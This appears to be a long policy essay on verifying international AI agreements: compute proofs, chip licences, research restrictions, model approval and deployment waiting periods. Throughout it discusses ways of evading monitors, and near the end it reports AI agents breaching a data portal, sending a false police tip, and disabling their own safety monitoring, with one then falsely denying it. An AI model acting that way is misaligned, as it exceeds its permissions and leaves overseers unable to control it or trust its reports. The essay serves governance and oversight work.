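Proving only a sample of tokens might make this practical. Suppose an owner sets aside 0.1% of a data centre's computing power for proofs. If proving a token takes a million times as much computing power as generating it, this is enough to prove one token in a billion. The inspector chooses which tokens to check after the owner has generated them all, so the owner can't know in advance which ones will be checked. By the same formula as for replay, an owner who falsified three billion tokens would have a 95% chance of failing a check.

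The objection is that each token depends on the whole conversation before it. If the proof has to cover an average of 10,000 earlier tokens, it takes a further 10,000 times as much computation, and the owner can prove only one token in 10 trillion. Supporters of sampling reply that the owner could also register hashes of the model's stored intermediate results and then prove just one step. But the intermediate results for a single token take up perhaps 30 kilobytes in a large recent model, so the owner could hide about 30 trillion bytes of data in a billion false steps, enough for the full training state of a large model.

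Measurements on somewhat larger models are more encouraging. zkLLM, a published proof system, takes about 803 seconds on one chip to prove one request to a model with 13 billion weights. A fleet of 200,000 chips might handle 17 billion such requests a day. If 100 of the chips produced proofs, they could check nearly 11,000 requests a day. If all of those passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of the day's requests were false. About five million false requests a day could still go undetected, but at 1,000 tokens each they would total only about 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP hidden in them would take more than 20 years.

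Proofs can also be wrong in a way that is hard to notice. If a programmer leaves a gap in the equations, the owner may be able to produce a valid certificate for a false statement.

Most earlier zero-knowledge proof systems covered only inference or light fine-tuning, on models of up to about 13 billion weights. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that such proofs can extend to the training of leading models. They note that enforcement of compute thresholds currently relies on developers' self-reports. To be practical at that scale, a proof system would have to add no more than a few per cent to the cost of training. Reducing this overhead is a mathematical problem with a clear measure of success, so AI systems may be able to do much of the work.

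### Licences and off switches inside the chip

Manufacturers could also build controls into the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and rates their technical feasibility on a four-point scale.

An offline licence gives a chip a fixed allowance of computation. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops until the owner enters a new code with the licensing authority's digital signature. The chip checks the signature itself, so it doesn't need an internet connection. Usage limits are narrower restrictions, such as allowing a chip to run only approved software or to work only with a small fixed set of other chips. Remote shutdown lets an authority switch a chip off by sending it a signal, so it works only if the signal reaches the chip. A chip with an offline licence eventually stops unless it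 receives a new code.

A licence can prevent a forbidden training run only if it allows each chip a small amount of computation. To stop a site with 100,000 H100s from performing 10^24 FLOP on one set of licences, the authority would have to allow each chip less than 10^19 FLOP, which the chip would use up in under seven hours. The authority would therefore have to issue new licence codes several times a day, presumably through an automatic process that inspectors could interrupt.

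Like location checks, these controls depend on the security of the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips, and that the supplier may also be untrustworthy. China, for example, would have to believe that an American chip had no second off switch that only the US government knew about.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the United States and China both have to approve a shutdown, the country that broke the rules can veto it. If both instead have to sign every licence, either can stop the other's data centres by refusing to sign. Licences therefore protect better against cheating than shutdown orders do, but they are more dangerous when the two countries are in a dispute.

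### Combining the methods

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whose lead researchers work at the policy institute RAND, combines many of these ideas in a six-layer design. The first layer uses security features in the chips, the second uses network taps, and the third uses sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

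The sensor layer works like a financial audit. Inspectors estimate from power readings how much computation the site performed, use replay to confirm how much the declared jobs needed, and compare the two. If they estimate 10^25 FLOP in a week and the declared jobs account for 8 × 10^24, the owner has to explain the remaining fifth. However, the amount of useful computation chips get from the same electricity depends on the work they are doing, and researchers don't yet have a good way to predict it.

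According to the proposal, each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Even if each of the six had only a 50% chance of revealing a violation, a violator would escape them all about 1.6% of the time, provided they failed independently. But the three layers that rely on people may well fail together, because a state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens all three. Counting those three as one layer raises the chance of escape to about 6%.

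The design is for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. It would suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but the MIRI agreement's much lower limit would need faster checks at smaller sites.

### Readiness and cost

In late 2026, the finer methods were still prototypes and designs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin had tested data-flow limits on four chips, and Amodo Design's wiping times for the GB200 were projections. Cankaya calls the complete system a working draft and invites experts to find mistakes in it. The field is also small. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that just over 100 researchers and engineers attended a May meeting on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

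In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could do so if they made a serious effort for five years. Elsewhere the report says "within a few years". One of its schemes would require special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, for analysing confidential records. The estimate allows for some unfavourable developments, including rapid algorithmic progress and large training runs spread over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

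*Verifying International Agreements on AI* found a plausible answer to every technical problem it identified, but expects that states could get around the chip-based and external devices until much more research and testing is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work.

The hardware itself may be fairly cheap. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate for Plan A of single-digit billions of dollars at first, and then perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For comparison, 20.2 million H100s at the mid-2025 price would cost about $630 billion. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Cankaya also wants installation to take weeks or months. These are design requirements, and nobody has yet shown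 that a complete system can meet them.

Lost computing time could cost more than the equipment. With daily wipes of the working memory and a 5% slowdown from software that makes computations repeatable, the owner would lose about 8% of the site's output, before counting the machines set aside for replay. An owner might accept this loss because a strict agreement could otherwise require switching the chips off.

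Timing may be a bigger problem than cost. Five years of serious effort beginning in late 2026 would end in late 2031, more than two years after the United States and China are supposed to reach agreement under Plan A. A deal made before the finer methods were ready would have to rely on resident inspectors, disconnected cables and power cuts, so the countries would give up more of the useful work their chips could do.

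## Restricting and monitoring AI research

Even if inspectors knew what every chip in the world was computing, they could not keep AI from advancing, because better methods and data would let developers build stronger models within the same compute limits. The MIRI agreement therefore restricts research as well as chips.

Research is much harder to monitor than chips, which come from a few factories, have serial numbers and draw power. A new training method may fit on a page, and anyone who understands it can carry it out of a guarded building in their head. The inspectors' main advantage is that most ideas in AI need to be tested on chips.

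### How many chips an idea needs

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind the open-weight models Llama 3 (Meta) and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each innovation's original paper. About half needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The MIRI agreement leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, which is enough to repeat those experiments in under two hours.

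These estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the published ones. But the leading companies had plenty of chips and little reason to be frugal, so their researchers might have managed with less. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median in 2028 will be around 10^24 FLOP, and the typical hardware will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett still concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

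But a small experiment may not reveal whether an idea is any good. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with older and newer methods and compared the compute each needed to perform equally well. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they attribute 88% of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest models had only about 29 million weights.

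The two findings are compatible. Inventing the transformer took little compute, and most of its value appeared only at large scale. A hidden team with 16 chips could come up with the next such idea, but it would struggle to distinguish that idea from the many that do well in small tests and fail in large ones. The team would also need a large cluster to get the full benefit.

That advantage might not last under a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because developers were scaling up. If a regime took away the large clusters, researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that work on small ones.

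### Whom to watch

The MIRI agreement would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored facilities, better AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. An international office would classify restricted research as either controlled, which could continue under monitoring, or prohibited, which members could not conduct, fund, teach, publish or host.

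Scher and colleagues estimate the number of people relevant to controls on AI research. The published contributor lists for six leading models add up to 2,708 names. Because some companies publish no such list, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

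Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of relevant AI researchers. That is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and notice when they change jobs. But the count starts from the people who build today's systems, and an entirely different approach to AI might come from a handful of people who are on no list and use ordinary computers.

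Most researchers would presumably stop if their work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. If 5,000 people had been doing this research, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 working full time. Scattered enthusiasts might achieve little, but the same number of people might achieve more if a government brought them together in one building.

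Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance:

| Target | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | whistleblowers; intelligence on known high-risk targets; intelligence to find unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations |
| Declared organisations (12) | automated code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work devices; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; registration of research plans; review before publication; education for researchers; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces |
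| Use of declared chips (5) | checks for new training methods; screening of prompts and answers; review of training data; screening for forbidden experiments; approved models only |
| Non-proliferation (3) | preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing algorithms and data secret |

Five of these, including all three in the last row, make violations less likely rather than revealing them, so they are not verification in the usual sense.

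### Covert projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find a secret project. The model for paying whistleblowers is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that gives them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The programme also lets them stay anonymous and protects them from retaliation.

The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. Suppose that each member has a 1% chance per year of reporting the project, independently of the others. With 500 staff, the chance of at least one report within a year is 99%. With 20 staff, it is 18%. A government can choose loyal staff or frighten staff into silence, and then the chances are no longer independent.

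Rewards for whistleblowers would be harder to arrange than in finance. The American programme pays informants out of fines, but a government running a secret project will not fine itself, so other states would have to provide the money. Scher and colleagues leave payments out of their draft, noting that such payments might look like paying citizens to defect on their own countries. The draft instead offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would forbid a report. Asylum has precedents, including a 1992 American law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with weapons or other high-technology expertise.

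The remaining mechanisms mostly help to follow up a suspicion. Researchers write down their ideas and results, so investigators with a search warrant may find these records. Sting operations, in which an agent poses as a recruiter for an illegal project, could catch researchers or chip owners who are willing to join one. Lie detectors provide weak evidence. The CIA requires all its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work as a screening tool.

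### Declared organisations

AI companies could go on serving existing models under a halt. Their staff would have the skills and the chips for forbidden research, so the verification authority might station full-time auditors in their offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

An AI auditor would have a harder job than a reactor inspector, who works for the home country's regulator and watches a physical process. Treaty auditors might be foreigners looking for forbidden ideas, and they would need much the same rare skills as the people they were auditing. They would also need more than access to the building. In *total research transparency would be nice*, a METR researcher describes the group's 2026 risk assessments at several AI companies. METR had to tie every question to a specific risk, could not ask a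 company to describe its training process in detail, and had to let companies redact what they had shared. A treaty could give auditors stronger rights, but they would still need the expertise to know what to ask.

Automated code review would cover more material while revealing less of it to inspectors. An AI system would screen all of a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and tell inspectors only whether it had found a violation, such as a program that implements a new training algorithm. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. The inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted everything, that nobody could trick the reviewing AI, and that the AI was not trying to sabotage the checks.

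It would also have to be accurate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models which of two safety research proposals was better. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among humans. Recognising a forbidden algorithm in finished code is probably easier than judging proposals. The result is more worrying for the registration of research plans, another item on Scher's list, because reviewers must foresee where the work might lead.

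A cheaper way to monitor research is to require signed statements. Five or more employees from different divisions would regularly declare that they knew of no restricted research, much as American executives must certify their companies' accounts. A competent conspiracy could easily get around this. Regulators could also test finished models. If a model is better than its declared compute and methods can explain, that suggests someone has been doing restricted research. But nobody can predict capability well enough for such a result to prove a violation.

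### New methods on monitored chips

One mechanism relies on the fact that many ideas are useful only at scale. Anyone who wanted to train a model on a monitored cluster would have to submit the code, and inspectors or software would check that it used no unknown method relevant to frontier AI. A covert team that had found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a big cluster, and nearly all of those would be monitored. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the check would deny such a team much of the benefit of its best ideas. The MIRI agreement's licensing rules, which allow only approved techniques, are a version of this check.

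Scher gives no direct precedent. A distant precedent is the START I treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the information needed to interpret it.

The obvious weakness is that a covert team can still use its discovery on its own chips. It is also unclear what counts as a new method. For *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had an AI sort 540 of the systems' solutions by novelty. None contained a component missing from the published literature, but most of those from the more efficient runs combined known components in unpublished ways. A reviewer who looked only for unknown components would therefore have passed all 540. Rejecting every new combination would have stopped a lot of routine engineering.

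### Four hard cases

Some safety methods also make AI more capable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) observes that work on learning from human feedback serves safety goals and has also improved search engines and translation. It suggests judging research by the balance between its effects on safety and on capability. That might be a good rule for a funder, but it is less suitable for a halt, because a method with a large safety benefit and a small capability gain would score well and still advance the frontier. Companies could also exploit the rule. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that they can present ordinary capability gains as safety progress by reporting measures that rise with both. The MIRI agreement considers only the effect on capability, so it would restrict a safety method with a large enough capability gain. The international office could then classify the work as controlled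 and let it continue under supervision.

Nine of Barnett's 36 innovations needed almost no computation, many of them because they perform the same calculation more efficiently. Their inventors did not have to train a large model to show that the result was the same, though they often needed many chips to test the speed. In pure mathematics, someone who finds a faster way to multiply matrices might not be thinking about AI at all. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) mentions that discoveries by AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, cut the training time of language models by 1%. The MIRI agreement restricts methods that "dramatically" reduce the compute required, so a single 1% saving would be legal, but about 110 of them together would cut the requirement to a third. The agreement also asks each country to set up a secure channel for reporting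 accidental discoveries, which works only if the discoverer recognises the implications before posting the result online.

*Chip design* is the easiest of the four to police. Designers depend on specialised software from a few companies, such as Synopsys and Cadence, and on files specific to the factory that will make the chip. Inspectors can also take a finished chip apart and measure its performance. Chip design would be restricted because efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. A commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* adds that decades of better chips would make AI progress much faster if a halt ever ended. Consumer chips are hard to separate from AI chips, since improvements to gaming hardware can also make it better at training AI.

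*Training on scattered hardware.* The MIRI agreement restricts methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities. These methods also have harmless uses. Hospitals, for example, can train a diagnostic model together without pooling their patients' records. How dangerous a method is depends on the scale it can reach, which its developer may not know. Verification also depends on this research. Setting a cap on the traffic between racks requires knowing how little traffic a training run needs, which the DiLoCo tests described earlier measured. A regime would probably have to allow such work in closed laboratories and keep some of the results secret.

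### Secrecy or publication

Governments have restricted the spread of research before. Under the "born secret" doctrine, American law has since 1946 treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the government to forbid inventors from publishing or even using an invention, and agencies have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography. Scher suggests that high-risk AI organisations submit their results for review before publication, with automated classifiers to keep the delay short.

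These precedents give only limited support for restricting AI research. In 1979, the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government later dropped the case as moot, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine violates freedom of speech. Export rules held back the private use of cryptography only until 1996. AI research is also more open than weapons research was, and some of it takes place in public code repositories, where a review before formal publication would come too late. The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a more encouraging precedent, because biologists themselves agreed there not to carry out certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

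Plan A would publish nearly everything. The AI Futures Project's *ai 2040 transparency plan* argues that outsiders could then check compliance by inspecting what is published, and that companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors would see them at once. Model weights would stay secret. Data centres that do research could send out only about 1 MB per second in total. A trillion-byte model could still leave in 12 days at that rate, so the plan would also copy all outgoing data to a public database, where a leak of that size would be hard to miss.

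The drawback is the leakage to covert projects mentioned earlier. The AI Futures Project very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors released only filtered reports, and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the facility without outside contact. Its staff say they are not security experts. They prefer publication because they consider bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. The METR researcher agrees that checking would become almost trivial, but points out that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. Another objection, from the discussion of *ai 2040 plan a*, is that people could use the published methods to improve open-weight models they had already downloaded.

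Secrecy fits a halt better, because there would be little new research to discuss in public and a lot of existing knowledge to contain. But secrecy makes verification harder, since each side must show the other's inspectors some of what it hides from everyone else.

### When AI does the research

Most of these mechanisms assume that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement takes effect. Inspectors would then have fewer people to monitor, and they could read everything the AI systems wrote without the legal and moral objections to spying on a person. Other monitoring would be harder, because a copy of a model has no home, career or colleagues who might talk, and its owner can make another in minutes. A covert project might also have only a few human employees who could expose it.

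AI systems are already good at some of this work. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight research problems. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt on each problem by 24 human experts. The strongest model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same result. It cost $282 per attempt, against $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

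An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run 288 such attempts in a month if the AI systems choosing the experiments ran elsewhere. A small hidden cluster is therefore more useful to a violator than it was when people had to design every experiment.

The problems in TasteVal were unusually well defined, however. On four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, and the models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to be sure of the drop. No model invented a new component, but neither did the human experts, so the test is weak evidence of which is better at inventing. The results were worse for AI in *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared over 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers went on to publish. On average, the agents' proposals matched the published ideas only 18% as well as human work did. Because this measures agreement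 with human researchers, an unusual idea that worked would score badly.

It is disputed whether thousands of AI systems working as researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and Wu used the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. It does so readily in their basic model, but hardly at all in a second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the leading AI systems. They had only 27 data points and do not know which model is right. If the second is right, a covert project would soon have more ideas than it could test. In either case, the project would need chips to run its AI researchers as well as their experiments.

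In declared data centres, classifiers could screen every prompt and answer for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, and Scher thinks that adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that nothing had bypassed the filter, and users could disguise their requests. Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models. The closest precedent, software meant to stop people from copying films and music, has a poor record.

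A regime could also try to prevent the creation of models that can do AI research. Scher gives the example of a rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. No current test can establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, and the rule would not affect the capable models that companies have already trained.

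Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research restrictions, and capable AI makes it worse. Today a covert project needs skilled people and chips. Once a model can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of the model's weights, which it could steal from a company or download if the developer has released them.

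## Controlling how finished models are released and used

The MIRI agreement concentrates on training, but Scher and colleagues concede that a regime also has to control inference, by more invasive means, once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running or could do much of the work of AI research. Models may soon meet the second condition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

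A finished model can help build stronger ones, its owner can improve it cheaply through further training, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot take them back. A regime therefore also needs controls after training: when a developer wants to release a model, when a chip loads it, when someone sends it a request, and when someone tries to copy or retrain it.

### Approval before release

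Under an approval rule, a developer gives a new model to government testers or a government-licensed firm, and may not sell access until they approve it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes American legislation that would require testing and let the government block a model's release, training or use inside the company if the risk to the public was unacceptable. The law would cover Anthropic, where Dario Amodei is chief executive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government this power to block models. Lifland expects contested decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle them, but still prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

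Testers need access to the model, enough time, and tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. A law can provide access and time, but such tests are harder to provide because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and Scher notes that current evaluation methods do not handle this well. When a model passes, the testers have found nothing dangerous, but it may still be unsafe.

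David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, wants to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of requiring approval, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Liability suits harms that a company can pay for and products that it can withdraw. If published weights cause a catastrophe, the company can neither pay for the harm nor withdraw the weights. Amodei wants safety rules in addition to liability, and wants companies that follow the rules to remain liable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

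American companies have so far made only voluntary promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that six companies signed on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Earlier that month, Karpf (2026) questioned in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow.

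A government can also withdraw a model after release if the developer still runs it on its own servers. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the order came days after their launch and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no good way to sort users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* states that the company disabled the models for every customer. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that the government later relaxed the order and Anthropic restored Fable 5 about two weeks after disabling it.

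It is encouraging that one order to one company quickly took two of the world's strongest models offline. But the order cut off all users because it could not single out the ones the government was worried about, and it would have achieved nothing if Anthropic had published the models' weights.

### Lists of approved models

Approval before release governs what a company sells. A list of approved models governs what a monitored chip may run, whoever owns the chip.

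The list can name the models that chips may run, name the ones they may not, or set a general limit such as a maximum size. A list of banned models is easy to evade if it identifies them by their hashes, because changing a single weight produces a new hash. With a list of permitted models, the altered copy would not match any entry, so the chip would not run it. Scher leans towards a list of permitted models because nobody can currently rule out that a given model could do forbidden research, so it is safer to start with an empty list and add models one at a time.

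To get a model onto the approved list, a developer could filter AI research out of its training data, try to make it forget that research after training, train it to refuse such work, or test whether the model is capable of it. Scher considers all of these methods currently fragile but still somewhat useful. Inspectors would also need proof of which model each chip was running. Approving a model's weights does not determine what people can do with them, since users can give the model better tools or set thousands of copies to work on one problem.

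### Screening what people ask for

If a capable model is on the list, the regime has to monitor how people use it. The classifiers described earlier could flag forbidden research. But if a service handled a billion requests a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would have to check a million innocent requests every day. A less sensitive classifier would miss more real violations. Research on AI often looks much like ordinary programming, and a careful user could also divide a project into small requests that seem harmless individually.

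Scher adds that running a model takes relatively few chips, so screening gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every cluster that could run one. The MIRI agreement leaves a gap because it exempts small clusters, which can have up to 1,280 GB of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 GB and leaves 280 GB for the calculations. An owner who had the weights could therefore run a very large model on an unmonitored cluster, slowly and for few users, without anybody screening the requests.

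### Stolen weights and cheap retraining

Scher doubts that company security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. The closest precedent Scher finds for international controls on the spread of model weights is a 2013 decision under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among about 40 states, to add "intrusion software" to its control list. That precedent is of limited help because export controls bind sellers and do not prevent theft.

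Anthropic's recent experience gives some idea of how much work security takes. In November 2026, the company postponed training its next model and moved staff to security and monitoring. According to The Straits Times, the staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were, but Anthropic already had some of the most capable models in the world when its staff found them.

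The caps on outgoing data described earlier would slow theft over the network, but they would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out, since a trillion bytes fit on a portable drive. A regime that relied on keeping weights secret would have to control people and storage devices at every site that held a copy, for as long as the model remained dangerous.

Someone who steals a model can use further training to change the behaviour its developer trained into it, such as refusing to help with certain requests. The MIRI agreement would ban such training above 10^23 FLOP and require approval above 10^22, but this would still allow a lot of training without approval. Training takes roughly six FLOP per weight for each token, so a run just below 10^22 FLOP on a model with 100 billion weights would cover about 17 billion tokens, the length of more than 100,000 books.

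That is probably too little to turn a weak model into a leading one, but far more than anyone should need to stop a model from refusing. The limit on further training can therefore hold back new abilities without protecting the safeguards that make existing abilities less dangerous. This also affects the list of approved models, because a model approved for refusing forbidden research may stop refusing after a few days of retraining on an unmonitored cluster.

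### Use inside the company

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Its researchers and AI agents can start using the model when training ends, or earlier, from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training). A rule that covered only releases would miss this internal use and might encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves.

Amodei proposes legislation that would directly address internal use. It would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, the overall pace of frontier AI development, and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new model to improve its successors, like the nine-month delay mentioned earlier but shorter. It would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities and last perhaps 60 to 90 days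 at first, though a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI will bring great benefits.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, works out how a similar rule could operate:

1. The developer regularly saves checkpoints during training and files a hash of each one with an auditor.
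2. For a fixed number of days, perhaps 10 to begin with and up to 90 later, the developer may use that checkpoint only for safety testing. It may continue to train the same model.
3. When the time is up, staff may use the checkpoint for other work.

The auditor could permit earlier use of one named checkpoint in an emergency, for example if a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained a patched one. annawang also considered blocking training of the next checkpoint, but decided that this would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing and let unused algorithmic improvements accumulate.

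The hash proves which weights the developer filed and when the wait began, but not that the weights went unused during the wait. To verify that, the auditor would have to see every internal job that ran a model and know what each job was for, which is the same problem as in auditing a cap on research compute.

### Whether the wait is long enough

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. The Straits Times sees the difference between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors.

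The main criticism of the waiting period is that it would delay AI progress only briefly. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland used the project's modelling to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
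|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months, for a wait of 60–90 days |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months, for a wait of 60–90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. It is still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, compared with the extra year or two that Amodei wrote of in his first essay on pacing.

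These estimates aren't independent, since both depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Under the same modelling, the effect of Anthropic's six-week postponement is only two or three days because the company's other research continues, though this is probably a slight underestimate.

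Lifland thinks a domestic rule cannot be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher, having compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Häggström now thinks that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison. Mowshowitz disputes the premise that careful work by the companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

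Besides adding months of delay, a waiting period guarantees testers some time with each model before that model can influence its successor. This would be useful even if the overall timeline hardly changed. A waiting period would be less useful under a full halt, because there would be few new models to apply it to.

### How late the companies find out

These controls work only if somebody notices violations quickly, and two incidents in 2026 took months to reach the authorities. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, Information Age, 2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable"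 (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026).

Monitoring can also fail because of the monitored AI systems themselves. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

In these cases AI agents did things nobody had asked for, which is different from people using AI for forbidden research. No treaty required the companies to look for either. But the companies controlled the agents and had far better access to their records than a foreign inspector would. In two months, 1,000 H100s can complete two training runs of 10^24 FLOP.

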